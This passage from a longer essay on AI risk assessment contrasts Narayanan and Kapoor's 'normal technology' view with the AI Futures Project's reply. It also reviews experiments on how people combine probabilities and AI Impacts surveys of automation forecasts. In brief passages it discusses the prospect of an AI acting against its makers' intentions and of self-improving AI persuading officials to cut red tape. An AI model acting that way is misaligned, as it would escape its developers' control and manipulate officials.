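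The previous section used cases like this to argue for examining capabilities together. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenders should focus on where attacks reach their victims. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against a forged message whoever wrote it. They argue that restrictions on the model will either block honest users or fail to stop determined criminals.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan applied this point to biological weapons in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, without deciding how capable AI will become.

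This is a good strategy against a conjunctive risk, but a weaker one when attackers can choose among many routes.

### Reading too much into one success

Before chatbots became common, several researchers argued that people were too quick to combine AI's separate successes into a picture of general intelligence.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in her 2021 essay *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* that success at a narrow task need not be progress towards general intelligence. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards much more general AI. Mitchell borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

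In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described how observers confuse performance with competence. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, listeners can assume that the person also knows roughly how far a frisbee flies and that nobody eats one. They make the same assumption about a program that produces the same caption. In 2017 that assumption was wrong, because image-labelling programs could not answer questions about such things.

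Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, gave a technical reason for the same caution. Neural networks had succeeded by fitting functions to data, which means adjusting a formula until its outputs match known examples. This was enough for some abilities people associate with thought, such as recognising objects or transcribing speech. But many animals have comparable abilities, and nobody credits them with human intelligence. Cats, for example, navigate better than the self-driving cars of the time, and parrots imitate speech.

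Darwiche also thought that researchers had lowered the standard of success without noticing. Early translation researchers measured how far a system fell short of perfection. Later, web users were happy with any translation that gave them the gist, so developers in effect measured how much better a system was than no translation at all. He concluded that nothing in recent AI came close to justifying fears of doomsday.

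Later progress has made many of these examples out of date. Ordinary chatbots now answer Brooks's frisbee questions. Darwiche doubted that neural networks could match a competent pupil on a middle-school science test, but in 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo system scored above 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in an eighth-grade exam. Modern systems also translate unusual text and understand accented speech far better than those he described. Mitchell's example of Deep Blue still holds, since chess computers did not develop into conversational machines. The example of GPT-3 is much weaker, because its successors use the same basic approach and can do far more kinds of work. A journalist wrote in Quanta Magazine that they had expected AI to find niche uses in mathematics, but by the summer of 2026 could see it changing the discipline.

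One of Darwiche's own examples supports the opposite side. He pointed out that AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, combined neural networks with search techniques and learning by self-play, some of which were decades old. Darwiche wanted to correct people who gave neural networks all the credit, but he was also describing a strong capability that came from combining familiar parts. In a footnote he passed on a remark by his colleague Mike Wellman that has held up better than Darwiche's verdict on doomsday: the surprising success of neural networks showed that AI can advance suddenly and that people should be prepared.

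The warning about performance and competence is still useful, even though the old examples no longer hold. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that simple operating systems are common student projects with plenty of public code. Google had not checked whether the agents copied any of it. The result was therefore little evidence of whether they could build something new, though Kapoor and his colleagues accepted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. The newsletter Turing Post describes a similar gap in ASI-Bench, a benchmark of sixty research projects in eleven sciences. Scores dropped sharply when the testers withheld the written procedure, so a good score with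 the procedure would have been a poor predictor of performance without it.

Terms such as "super intelligent" may encourage people to infer other abilities from one. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such terms distort how people understand computer systems and misdirect public concern. However, this inference is safer than it was in 2017, because the same model now often has many abilities. A model that writes good code, for example, can usually summarise a contract too.

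### What a test can settle

Another practical reason to assess particular threats is that people can test them. Suppose that, in a threat model, an attacker must complete four steps with the help of an AI system. Testers try the third step 100 times, under the conditions the attacker would face, and the system always fails. Its true success rate is then probably below 3%, because a system that succeeded 3% of the time would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The attack is no more likely to succeed than its least likely step, so testing this one step is enough to estimate an upper limit on the probability that the whole attack succeeds by that route.

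The result also helps the developer decide what to do next. If the system starts to pass the third step, the developer can restrict that ability or warn the people who guard the target.

A claim that AI's capabilities are dangerous "all together" is much harder to test than a claim about a single capability. If people answer every reassuring result by saying that the danger lies in some other combination, no finite number of tests could refute the claim. Ten capabilities can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. Testers can try only a few of these, and they need a threat model to choose which. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that some writers treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. If AGI is assumed to overcome every obstacle, pointing out particular obstacles cannot count against the idea.

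Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction. They call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of a catastrophe caused by an AI acting against its makers' intentions is speculative in the same way, whereas the risk of nuclear war mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee. They also object to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor known rules to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

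The testability argument is sound, but it supports only limited conclusions. The 3% limit applies to one version of one system, under the conditions the testers tried. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A general warning is harder to test than a specific threat model, but that is not evidence that the warning is false.

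### The AI Futures Project's reply

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, published a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that they studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a study cited in the reply found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

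The most damaging objection to task-by-task assessment is that it relies on somebody making a decision that an assessor can examine, and people can use a general AI product without any such decision. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without a committee's approval. People can use one product this way for thousands of different tasks before anyone has assessed it for any of them.

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the early users that matter most. It points out that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, although military competition is central to arms races. Few rules prevent AI companies from using new models immediately in their own research. The project predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop (recursive self-improvement), and that the resulting systems will overcome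 obstacles in other areas, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. A single development would then remove all the separate speed limits.

It also argues that the limits may be less firm than they look. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that AI learns inefficiently from its data, and that could change. The comparison is not quite fair, because teenagers already have many years of practice at seeing and moving, but it gives no reason to think that AI must always need decades.

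The reply rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. With both nuclear war and AI, people have to judge the risk without knowing facts that could be decisive. The AI Futures Project compares the dismissal of speculative risks to early March 2020, when some commentators saw Covid growing exponentially, while others thought that predicting a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions and waited too long for proof. One case chosen in hindsight can't show how often such alarms are justified, and the reply also mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. It is harder to answer the reply's more general point that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety.

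### How Narayanan and Kapoor answered

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they thought it mostly didn't engage with their arguments. Self-improvement is the main issue for the AI Futures Project, but Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed it in their essay. They explained that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious disadvantages of failing to modernise.

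Narayanan and Kapoor also disputed the figures on adoption. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% shows how much survey results depend on the question asked. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that having access to a tool differs from regularly using it for serious decisions. But even 12% of doctors is many people making medical judgements with a product that no hospital had chosen for the purpose.

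In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to cause harm. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against deliberate misuse. For misuse, their case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI. They note that automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, and that defenders eventually benefited because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. They admit that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids could suffer from AI-assisted attacks before their defences improve.

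In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. The guide had already acknowledged that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. The two sides agree that AI may become far more capable, but disagree about whether greater capability can remove the barriers posed by institutions, physical work and human habits.

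### Observations that would count against each side

Evidence about how AI is used would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but news of a more capable model does not, since they say that even a breakthrough should leave their view unchanged. If hospitals, courts and airlines handed consequential decisions to AI within a year or two of a laboratory advance, without the usual trials, the speed limits on adoption would have failed where they are supposed to be strongest. It would count against their account of misuse if attackers kept a lasting advantage after defenders had received the same AI. A serious harm from several systems that had each passed a careful assessment for their own tasks would expose a gap in the method, especially if no threat model had included the combination.

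They also expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on AI's ability to lie at the human level. If AI clearly outperformed people in either area, that would weaken the argument that its ability is limited to near human performance.

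The AI Futures Project's position is easier to test by a set date. In its reply, the project expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within ten years, so it will have been wrong if 2035 passes without one. Its position would also lose support if AI did improve itself and became much more capable, but medicine, transport and government still took decades to change. Surveys of what people use AI for, and how much they rely on it, could show this long before 2035.

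Narayanan and Kapoor complain about claims that are hard to refute, but they offer few dates, so their own claims are open to the same complaint. When asked what 2027 would be like, they said it would be much like 2025. That is a loose standard, and some mathematicians could already dispute it for their own field. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for comparing AI agents, may lead to a better test. They plan to turn it into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular areas of work. They accept that their claims about outside barriers will face much more pressure once agents reach those thresholds.

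## Experiments on how people combine separate risks

Each side of the AI debate suspects the other of combining risks badly, either by overlooking what several capabilities can do together or by believing too readily in a disaster that needs many things to happen. Psychologists have tested people for both mistakes since the 1970s, using questions about gambles, factory faults, medicines, fleas and cigarettes. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers. None of the experiments below involved AI, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference.

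### The chance of all and the chance of any

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. The choices showed that people judged the probability of a combination to be too close to the probabilities of its parts. As a result, they overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

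The errors can be large. In the earlier example of three independent conditions with a probability of 0.3 each, someone who answered with the probability of a single condition would say 0.3 both for "all" and for "at least one". The right answers are 0.027 and 0.657.

Hundreds of experiments have confirmed that people overestimate the probability of joint events. In the best-known version, people read about a woman who resembles a stereotypical feminist and commonly judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

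Learning more about separate events does not seem to stop people from overestimating the chance that they happen together. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) showed 29 students, most of whom had taken a statistics course, five boxes with different mixes of solid and striped marbles. The students watched a computer draw 40 marbles from each box and then judged the chance of particular draws, such as a solid marble from the red box and a striped one from the green box. Then they watched 40 more draws from each box and answered again. They got better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely (the correlation with the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62), but their estimates for the pairs were still 17 percentage points too high on average, compared with 18 in the first round.

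Nilsson and colleagues explain the pattern with a weighted average:

judged P(A and B) = β × (the lower probability) + (1 − β) × (the higher probability)

The weight β lies between 0.5 and 1, so the less likely event counts for more. With the weight of 0.8 used in the analysis, events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 give a joint estimate of 0.56, when the correct answer is 0.40. A person who estimates this way will rank combinations fairly well but overestimate nearly all of them, as the students did. For most students, the formula predicted their answers better than multiplication did.

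Averaging also accounts for a mistake people make with "or". Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone. They tested whether people were reading the phrase as "A or B, but not both" and found that this did not explain the mistake. The average of two unequal numbers is lower than the higher one, so people who average will make this mistake whenever the two events differ in probability.

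People probably use more than one method. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether one caused another, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. People's strategies seemed to change with the situation, but all of them led to overestimates.

### A whisky production line

Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, gave students a task close to a simple risk assessment. A whisky production line has four steps, each with a known, independent chance of causing an error. The student estimates the chance of at least one error in the finished product.

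In their example the chances are 0.05, 0.02, 0 and 0.01. The exact answer comes from multiplying the chances that each step goes well and subtracting the result from 1:

1 − (0.95 × 0.98 × 1 × 0.99) = 0.078

Adding the four risks gives 0.08, which is very close to the true combined risk. Averaging them gives 0.02, about a quarter of it. Adding also fails when the risks are larger, as the second row of this table shows with invented numbers.

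| Risk at each step | Correct total | By adding | By averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 2%, 0%, 1% | 7.8% | 8% | 2% |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 76% | 120% | 30% |

Other students got the same problem stated as the chance that each step would go well (0.95, 0.98, 1 and 0.99). They had to estimate the chance of a faultless product, which is 0.922. Averaging gives 0.98, which is only about 0.06 too high but implies a 2% risk of a fault when the real risk is nearly 8%.

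In the first experiment, half of the 40 students worked on the whisky line, and the other half got the same numbers in a story about four strains of virus that determined how much of a substance was in the blood. Everyone solved 36 problems without help, practised on 60 more with the correct answer shown after each, and then retook the test with a few extra problems. Before the practice, the answers of 78% of the students fit a formula that adds or averages better than one that multiplies, and the direction of their errors suggested that most were averaging.

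Practice cut the typical error from 23 percentage points to 9, but few students had learned to multiply. Those estimating the chance of at least one error mostly switched from averaging to adding, with corrections to stop the total from getting too high. Some reported only a fixed share of the sum, such as 80%, and a couple refused to go above about 70%. The only students who clearly multiplied were some of those judging the chance of a faultless whisky. In a second experiment, with another 40 students and some easier problems, the faultless-whisky version was again the only one in which multiplication described the trained students better.

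Juslin and colleagues think the reason is limited working memory. Someone without a calculator considers the numbers one at a time and adjusts a running estimate. This suits adding, where each number has the same effect whatever came before it, better than multiplying, where each number's effect depends on all the earlier ones. A 30% risk at the last step of the production line adds 30 percentage points if nothing else could go wrong, but only about ten if three earlier steps with the same risk have already brought the total to 66%. People can multiply when they remember the answer, as with 0.5 × 0.5, but rarely when there are four awkward numbers.

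Many students seemed to realise that the risks interact but struggled with the calculation, so the researchers do not conclude that people are ignorant of probability. People also have little reason to learn a better method than adding from experience. Adding gives nearly the right answer as long as the total risk is below about 20%, and the small error hardly matters when the separate risks are rough guesses. For example, an assessor with five unrelated routes to a harm, each with a 1% chance, can safely put the total risk at 5%. Averaging is far worse, because it would still give 1% if there were fifty routes.

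People use the same shortcuts when a risk repeats over time. In a 1997 study by Doyle that Juslin and colleagues describe, people estimated the total risk over several years from the risk in a single year. Many added the yearly risks, some averaged them, and a tiny minority used the correct method.

### Hazards that strengthen each other

Adding risks goes wrong in a different way when one hazard makes another worse, unlike the faults on the production line, which don't affect each other. About 2 in 100 heavy smokers will develop cancer of the oesophagus during their lives, as will about 6 in 100 heavy drinkers. Among people who smoke and drink heavily, about 29 in 100 will, far more than the 8 you would get by adding. *Helping Individuals to Understand Synergistic Risks* (Dawson, Johnson and Luke, 2013) uses these figures and describes the likely mechanism, in which alcohol lines the tissue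 of the oesophagus and makes the toxins in tobacco smoke stick to it and penetrate it.

*Do People Believe Combined Hazards Can Present Synergistic Risks?* (Dawson, Johnson and Luke, 2012) reports two experiments in which participants read about combinations of hazards and judged whether each scenario was possible. The joint risk either equalled the sum of the separate risks or exceeded it by various amounts. As the extra risk grew, the number of people who believed in it fell roughly linearly. Beliefs also depended on the particular hazards, for example on whether the researchers named the drugs in a combination.

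Doubting large synergies more than small ones can be reasonable, since large ones may well be rarer. It is more worrying that people kept to low estimates for certain combinations even though the scientific evidence pointed to a higher risk. If they judge other hazards in the same way, they will be most sceptical of the combinations that do the most damage.

In a further study, the group asked participants to explain their answers. Many understood that hazards can strengthen each other and usually had a rough mechanism in mind, such as a chemical reaction between two drugs. Others reasoned that combining two hazards just means adding one to the other. The researchers found little sign that people judge the joint risk to be smaller than the sum of the separate risks (sub-additive combination).

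That was a surprise, because many earlier studies had found sub-additive judgements. The difference may come from how researchers asked the question. According to Dawson, Johnson and Luke (2014), in *Using risk model judgements to better understand perceptions of synergistic risks*, earlier research had relied on measures of doubtful validity. Suppose a person rates smoking at 6 on a seven-point scale and drinking at 5. They can't rate the combination at 11, so their answers look sub-additive whatever they believe. Dawson and colleagues instead asked people to judge the combination relative to its parts, which avoided this problem. They also found that people recognised a synergy more readily if they had experience of the hazards or a good opportunity to learn about them.

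Familiarity also seems to matter in an earlier study. In *Assessing Perceptions of Synergistic Health Risk*, Hampson, Andrews and colleagues (2003) asked 604 people to rate three combinations of hazards and each hazard alone. A large majority saw that drinking and driving together are more dangerous than either alone. They did not see this for smoking and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in some houses, although that combination is also strongly synergistic. They also did not see it for smoking while driving, where the real synergy is low.

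The result for radon is quite striking because Hampson and colleagues used a lenient definition of synergy. They counted a rating as synergistic if the combination scored higher than each single hazard, even if it didn't exceed their sum. On a scale that asked for relative ratings, more people recognised the synergy if they had rated the single hazards before the combination.

How people respond to the number of dangers also depends on what they can compare. In *One too many?* (2017), Dawson, Johnson and Luke presented a scenario with zero, one, two or three risk factors. Participants who saw only one version gave almost the same average judgement for zero, one and two factors, but a much higher one for three. Participants who saw the number change raised or lowered their judgements in fairly even steps. A third study suggested that the jump may occur when there are many risk factors relative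 to how vulnerable the potential victim is.

### When a longer list makes a harm seem less likely

A person can know that a harm has several causes without knowing how to combine the risks. For a long time the main finding was that listing the causes of an outcome makes it seem more likely. If a doctor names the ways a patient could survive, survival seems more probable. Each named cause makes the outcome come to mind more easily and seems like more evidence for it.

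Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that the result can reverse when the list includes a probability for each cause. They told 376 people about a fictional infection that everyone has a 58% chance of catching from flea bites. People rated the likelihood on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100.

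| What people read besides the 58% total | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea carries the infection | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea carry it, listed by name | 61 |
| Seven kinds carry it, with a probability for each, adding up to 58% | 48 |

Adding even one very unlikely cause can lower people's estimate of a risk. In another experiment, 308 people read about a medicine that causes headaches. Some learned that it does so in 70% of users by acting on a protein. Others learned that it also causes headaches in another 0.001% of users through a second protein, which raises the total to 70.001%. The second group rated a headache as less likely, giving it 6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.5 in the first group.

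The effect was largest in an experiment with 1,000 people about vitamin B12 deficiency, which supposedly harmed the immune system in 96% of people. Participants who read that figure gave an average judgement of 79, while those who read 21 small percentages adding up to 96% gave an average of 54. The second group was also slightly less likely to want to see where to buy the vitamin (43.5% against 50.5%).

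Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that small probabilities make people think of reasons why the harm will not happen, and that people then blend these thoughts in a way that resembles averaging. When participants wrote down their thoughts, 16% of those from the group that saw separate probabilities were about why the harm was unlikely, compared with 10% from the group that saw only the total. The difference supports their account but is small.

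Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the original data and found that most people did not show the effect. In most of the experiments, the majority gave answers near the correct total whether or not they had seen the list. The average fell mainly because a small group gave extremely low answers.

To learn what that group was doing, Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea experiment with 200 new participants and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the probabilities, which gives about 8%. Others had used outside knowledge, for example that not everyone reports an infection. The unlikelihood effect was strong among people who didn't mention the 58% total in their explanation and absent among those who did. People may have invented some of these explanations after the fact, so this evidence is not conclusive by itself.

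The wording of the question may be part of the problem, because some people who seem to underestimate the total may be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers asked separately how likely people were to catch the infection from "a specific flea" and from "any type of flea". The list of probabilities strongly lowered answers to the first question but did not affect answers to the second.

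This explanation does not account for the whole effect. After the researchers had helped people understand the numbers, a clear difference remained in the vitamin scenario and in one where two kinds of pollen had a 46% and a 40% chance of causing an allergic reaction. Still, their results change what we should expect from a group of judges. If eight members of a committee of ten put a risk at 58% and two put it at 8%, the average is 48%. No member holds that view, and discussing how the two arrived at 8% would be more useful than a general warning about bias.

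People make similar mistakes when a list contains different harms, rather than several routes to the same harm as in those experiments. Khan and Kupor (2017), in *Risk (Mis)Perception*, found that a medicine that may cause seizures seems less threatening if it may also cause congestion and fatigue. Mourali and Yang (2023), in *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making*, examined this in eight studies with 5,152 people. In one design, described in *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, one medicine has a 30% chance of causing abdominal cramps, and another has the same chance of causing cramps plus a 1% chance of causing blurred vision. The second medicine is riskier, but people judged it to be less risky overall. Across the studies, they were also more willing to take the riskier medicine.

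Mourali and Yang explain the effect by saying that people turn numbers into categories. A 30% risk becomes "high" and a 1% risk becomes "low", so the combination seems to fall somewhere in between. The effect vanished when one side effect was extremely likely or when the task required people to use the exact numbers. People are thus much less likely to make the mistake when they calculate the combined risk than when they form an impression of it.

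### Explanations that improved judgement

Juslin and colleagues had the most complete success, and they got it by changing the scale. In their third experiment, with 36 students, one group saw the risks on the production line as points instead of percentages, using the formula

points = −100 × log₂(1 − p)

On this logarithmic scale, a 50% risk is 100 points. Two independent 50% risks add up to 200 points, which corresponds to a 75% chance of at least one error. The logarithm lets people add points instead of multiplying probabilities, which is easier. After practice, the group using this scale gave almost perfect answers. Another group saw each risk as a partly coloured bar and did no better than those who saw ordinary percentages, because the students still had to combine the bars correctly.

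Reducing the load on memory can also help. In a second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues gave people memory aids with the probabilities of the single events. The participants' estimates of joint probabilities improved, and the overestimation shrank but did not disappear.

Ingendahl and colleagues tested two simple aids on the flea problem, in experiments with about 400 people each. They measured the unlikelihood effect, the gap between the groups, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Without help, the gap was 0.70. A pie chart of the probabilities reduced it to 0.23, and practice on a similar sum, about the share of people in a town who own each make of car, removed it. The aids worked less well in other scenarios. The pie chart reduced the gap from 1.39 to 0.87 for the vitamin, and the practice sum reduced it from 0.85 to 0.37 for the pollen.

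In the medication studies, Mourali and Yang removed the error with graphs that emphasised how the risks add up, such as stacked bars. But combined displays are not always easier to understand. In *Using Separate Single-Outcome Risk Presentations Instead of Integrated Multioutcome Formats Improves Comprehension*, Wallace, Weissler and colleagues (2024) found that people understood the risks of several medical outcomes better when each outcome had its own display. Readers may need to understand the parts separately before a combined chart helps them.

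Synergy is harder to explain because the combined risk isn't the sum of the separate risks. In their 2013 experiment, Dawson and colleagues gave 127 postgraduate management students one of four booklets about oesophageal cancer. The control booklet said only that alcohol and tobacco each raise the risk. The other three added an explanation of how the two interact in the body, the cancer rates shown as black squares in a grid of 100, or both. Every student then read that 2 in 100 heavy smokers and 6 in 100 heavy drinkers develop the disease. They were asked whether the risk for someone who does both is less than, equal to or more than the sum, and to estimate how many in 100 such people would develop it.

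| Booklet | Students | Said the joint risk exceeds the sum | Estimated 27 to 31 in 100 (correct: 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | 43% | 0% |
| Mechanism | 32 | 53% | 7% |
| Cancer rates | 28 | 68% | 59% |
| Mechanism and cancer rates | 37 | 78% | 51% |

Only the booklet with both kinds of information produced a statistically significant increase in the share of students who recognised the synergy. But the groups were small, so the difference between 68% and 78% could easily be chance. Perhaps more remarkably, about a quarter of the students who had just seen grids with 2, 6 and 29 black squares still failed to say that the joint risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks. Skill with numbers made no significant difference.

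Students who read only about the mechanism were the most inclined to say they would give up smoking if they were heavy smokers and drinkers, even though a different booklet was best for understanding. The researchers suspect that the grids may have softened the message, since they also show the 71 people who stay healthy.

Earlier attempts to help people understand combined risks had mixed results. Dawson and colleagues recount that pie charts did not help people understand the joint risk of radon and smoking, and that bar graphs failed in another study. One-to-one training with repeated feedback worked, but it took an hour or more per person. The pie charts may have failed because their slices always add up to the whole, which suits separate categories but is misleading for two hazards that strengthen each other.

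### What might carry over to AI

The direction of the error depends on how the parts combine. People will probably overestimate the chance that an attack needing five independent steps succeeds, as critics of elaborate disaster scenarios suspect. They will probably underestimate the chance that at least one of twenty possible attacks succeeds, as people who worry about combined threats suspect. If two AI tools make each other more dangerous in an unfamiliar way, many people may miss much of the extra risk. A single threat model can contain all of these structures, such as several routes with several steps each, and the errors then partly cancel. The experiments therefore can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI as a whole.

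Expertise might help less than one would hope. In the marble experiment, students learned more about each box but still overestimated the pairs. By analogy, specialists in speech, vision and robotics could each know their own area thoroughly and still combine their knowledge badly. However, professional risk analysts can multiply with spreadsheets instead of in their heads, so the most common error in these experiments is also the easiest for them to avoid.

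Assessors who use a spreadsheet still have to decide which calculation to do. In the production-line experiment, the experimenters supplied every probability and told participants that the steps were independent, but nobody can guarantee independence for AI capabilities that rest on shared methods. In the example with three conditions of 0.3, the crude answer of 0.3 to both questions would be right if the conditions always held or failed together. An answer that looks wrong in the laboratory could then be closer to the truth than one reached by careful multiplication. Synergy can't be calculated from separate rates either. Researchers found the extra risk from combining smoking and drinking by counting cancer cases among people who did both.

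The findings on lists could matter for how people write about AI risk. A report that names ten routes to a disaster without numbers may make the disaster seem more likely than the evidence warrants, while one that gives each route a 2% chance may make it seem less likely. Listing a grave danger beside several trivial ones might make the whole set seem less serious. No one has tested these effects for AI, but researchers could do so easily by giving different readers the same report in different formats. Until then, it seems sensible for authors to state the combined figure next to the separate ones and explain how they calculated it.

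## Forecasts and opinions about AI's parts and about the whole

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, has run the closest thing to an experiment of this kind about AI itself. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues answered its survey. Different people got different versions of some questions, and two of these versions come close to asking about AI's parts and about the whole.

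### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts asked one group of survey respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same about every occupation. It assigned people to the groups at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. It told both to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks (1,714 answers) and by 2116 for occupations (774 answers).

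The occupation date should be no later than the task date, because a machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job, including the task of putting them together in the right order. Yet the occupation date was 69 years later, and the gaps in the two earlier surveys were even larger.

| Survey | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
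| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates reflect what researchers thought in 2023, before most of the progress that now shapes the debate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group ran a fourth survey in 2024 and would publish the results soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field from April 2026, still used the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

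Articles that report the survey's dates usually give only the earlier one, for tasks. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the task date, and one gave both the task and occupation dates.

### Why the two dates differ

AI Impacts asked each person for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski found the gap in the original answers too, so this method of combining them did not create it.

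| Median answer in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until an even chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The method affects how meaningful the 2116 forecast is. When Adamczewski plotted the chance that people gave to full automation of occupations by 2100, one large cluster lay near zero and another near certainty, with the average falling between them. Half the respondents also gave probabilities only for the next 10, 20 and 50 years, so for them any probability after 2073 comes from the fitted curve. Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions, which gives an even chance by 2073. Pooling produces a convenient headline figure but hides the disagreement that needs explaining.

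Wording alone can change these forecasts a lot. People who were given years and asked for probabilities put an even chance of AI being able to do every task 34 years away, while those given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. Evidently, few AI researchers have a settled date in mind. Calling the larger gap between the "task" and "occupation" forecasts a framing effect doesn't explain why those words make people answer so differently.

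*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the survey paper, offers two ideas, one of which is that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey gives some reason to doubt this, because most of the researchers asked about occupations were not thinking of manual trades. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56).

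The other explanation is that people answered the occupation question as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction. This is easier to believe because the 2026 review makes the same mistake, describing the occupation estimate as requiring "economic deployment". If a careful review can contain this mistake, researchers hurrying through a survey could make it too. Experts also readily separate capability from adoption when asked about the economy. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, in which most experts expected significant AI progress but no economic transformation in the near term.

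"Task" may also suggest a neat exercise with clear instructions, whereas someone in an occupation has to work out what needs doing. On that reading, respondents expected machines to master all the pieces of a job decades before they could do the whole job. This would weaken the argument that AI becomes dangerous once it gains the last missing capability, since it implies that combining capabilities is itself slow.

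The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before the occupation group gave a date for all jobs, they gave dates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then for the job they expected to be among the last. Full automation cannot come before the hardest job is automated, so having just thought about that job may have made this group more careful, and 2047 may be the less considered of the two answers. That would fit the laboratory finding that people overestimate the chance of many things all coming true.

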